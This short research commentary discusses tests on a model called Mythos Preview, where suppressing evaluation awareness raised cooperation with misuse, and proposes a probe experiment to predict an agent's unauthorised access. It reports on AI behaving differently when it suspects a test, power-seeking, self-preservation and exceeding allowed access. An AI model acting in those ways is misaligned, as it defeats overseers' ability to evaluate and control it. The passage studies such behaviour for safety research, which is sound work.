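Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview was holding back because it suspected a test. Suppressing representations of evaluation awareness in an early version modestly increased its cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Those limited effects are mildly reassuring, but we would also expect them if the edits removed only part of the model's suspicion, or if the scenarios gave it little reason to seek power.

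A better test would run an agent on matched jobs where extra access is sometimes useful and sometimes forbidden, and record its activations before it decides what to do. The researchers would first check whether the probe predicts unauthorised access better than the job description, the errors and the commands so far. They would then hold the probe's score at its ordinary level in some of the runs heading towards unauthorised access, using a random direction as a control. Finally, they would repeat the test in a setting that was not in the probe's training data.

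Such a test would require many tasks because the behaviour is rare. At the rate Azarm and colleagues confirmed, a researcher would need about 7,000 to collect 100 cases. Blocking the official route would produce cases faster, but the researcher would then have to show that the probe also works when that route is open.
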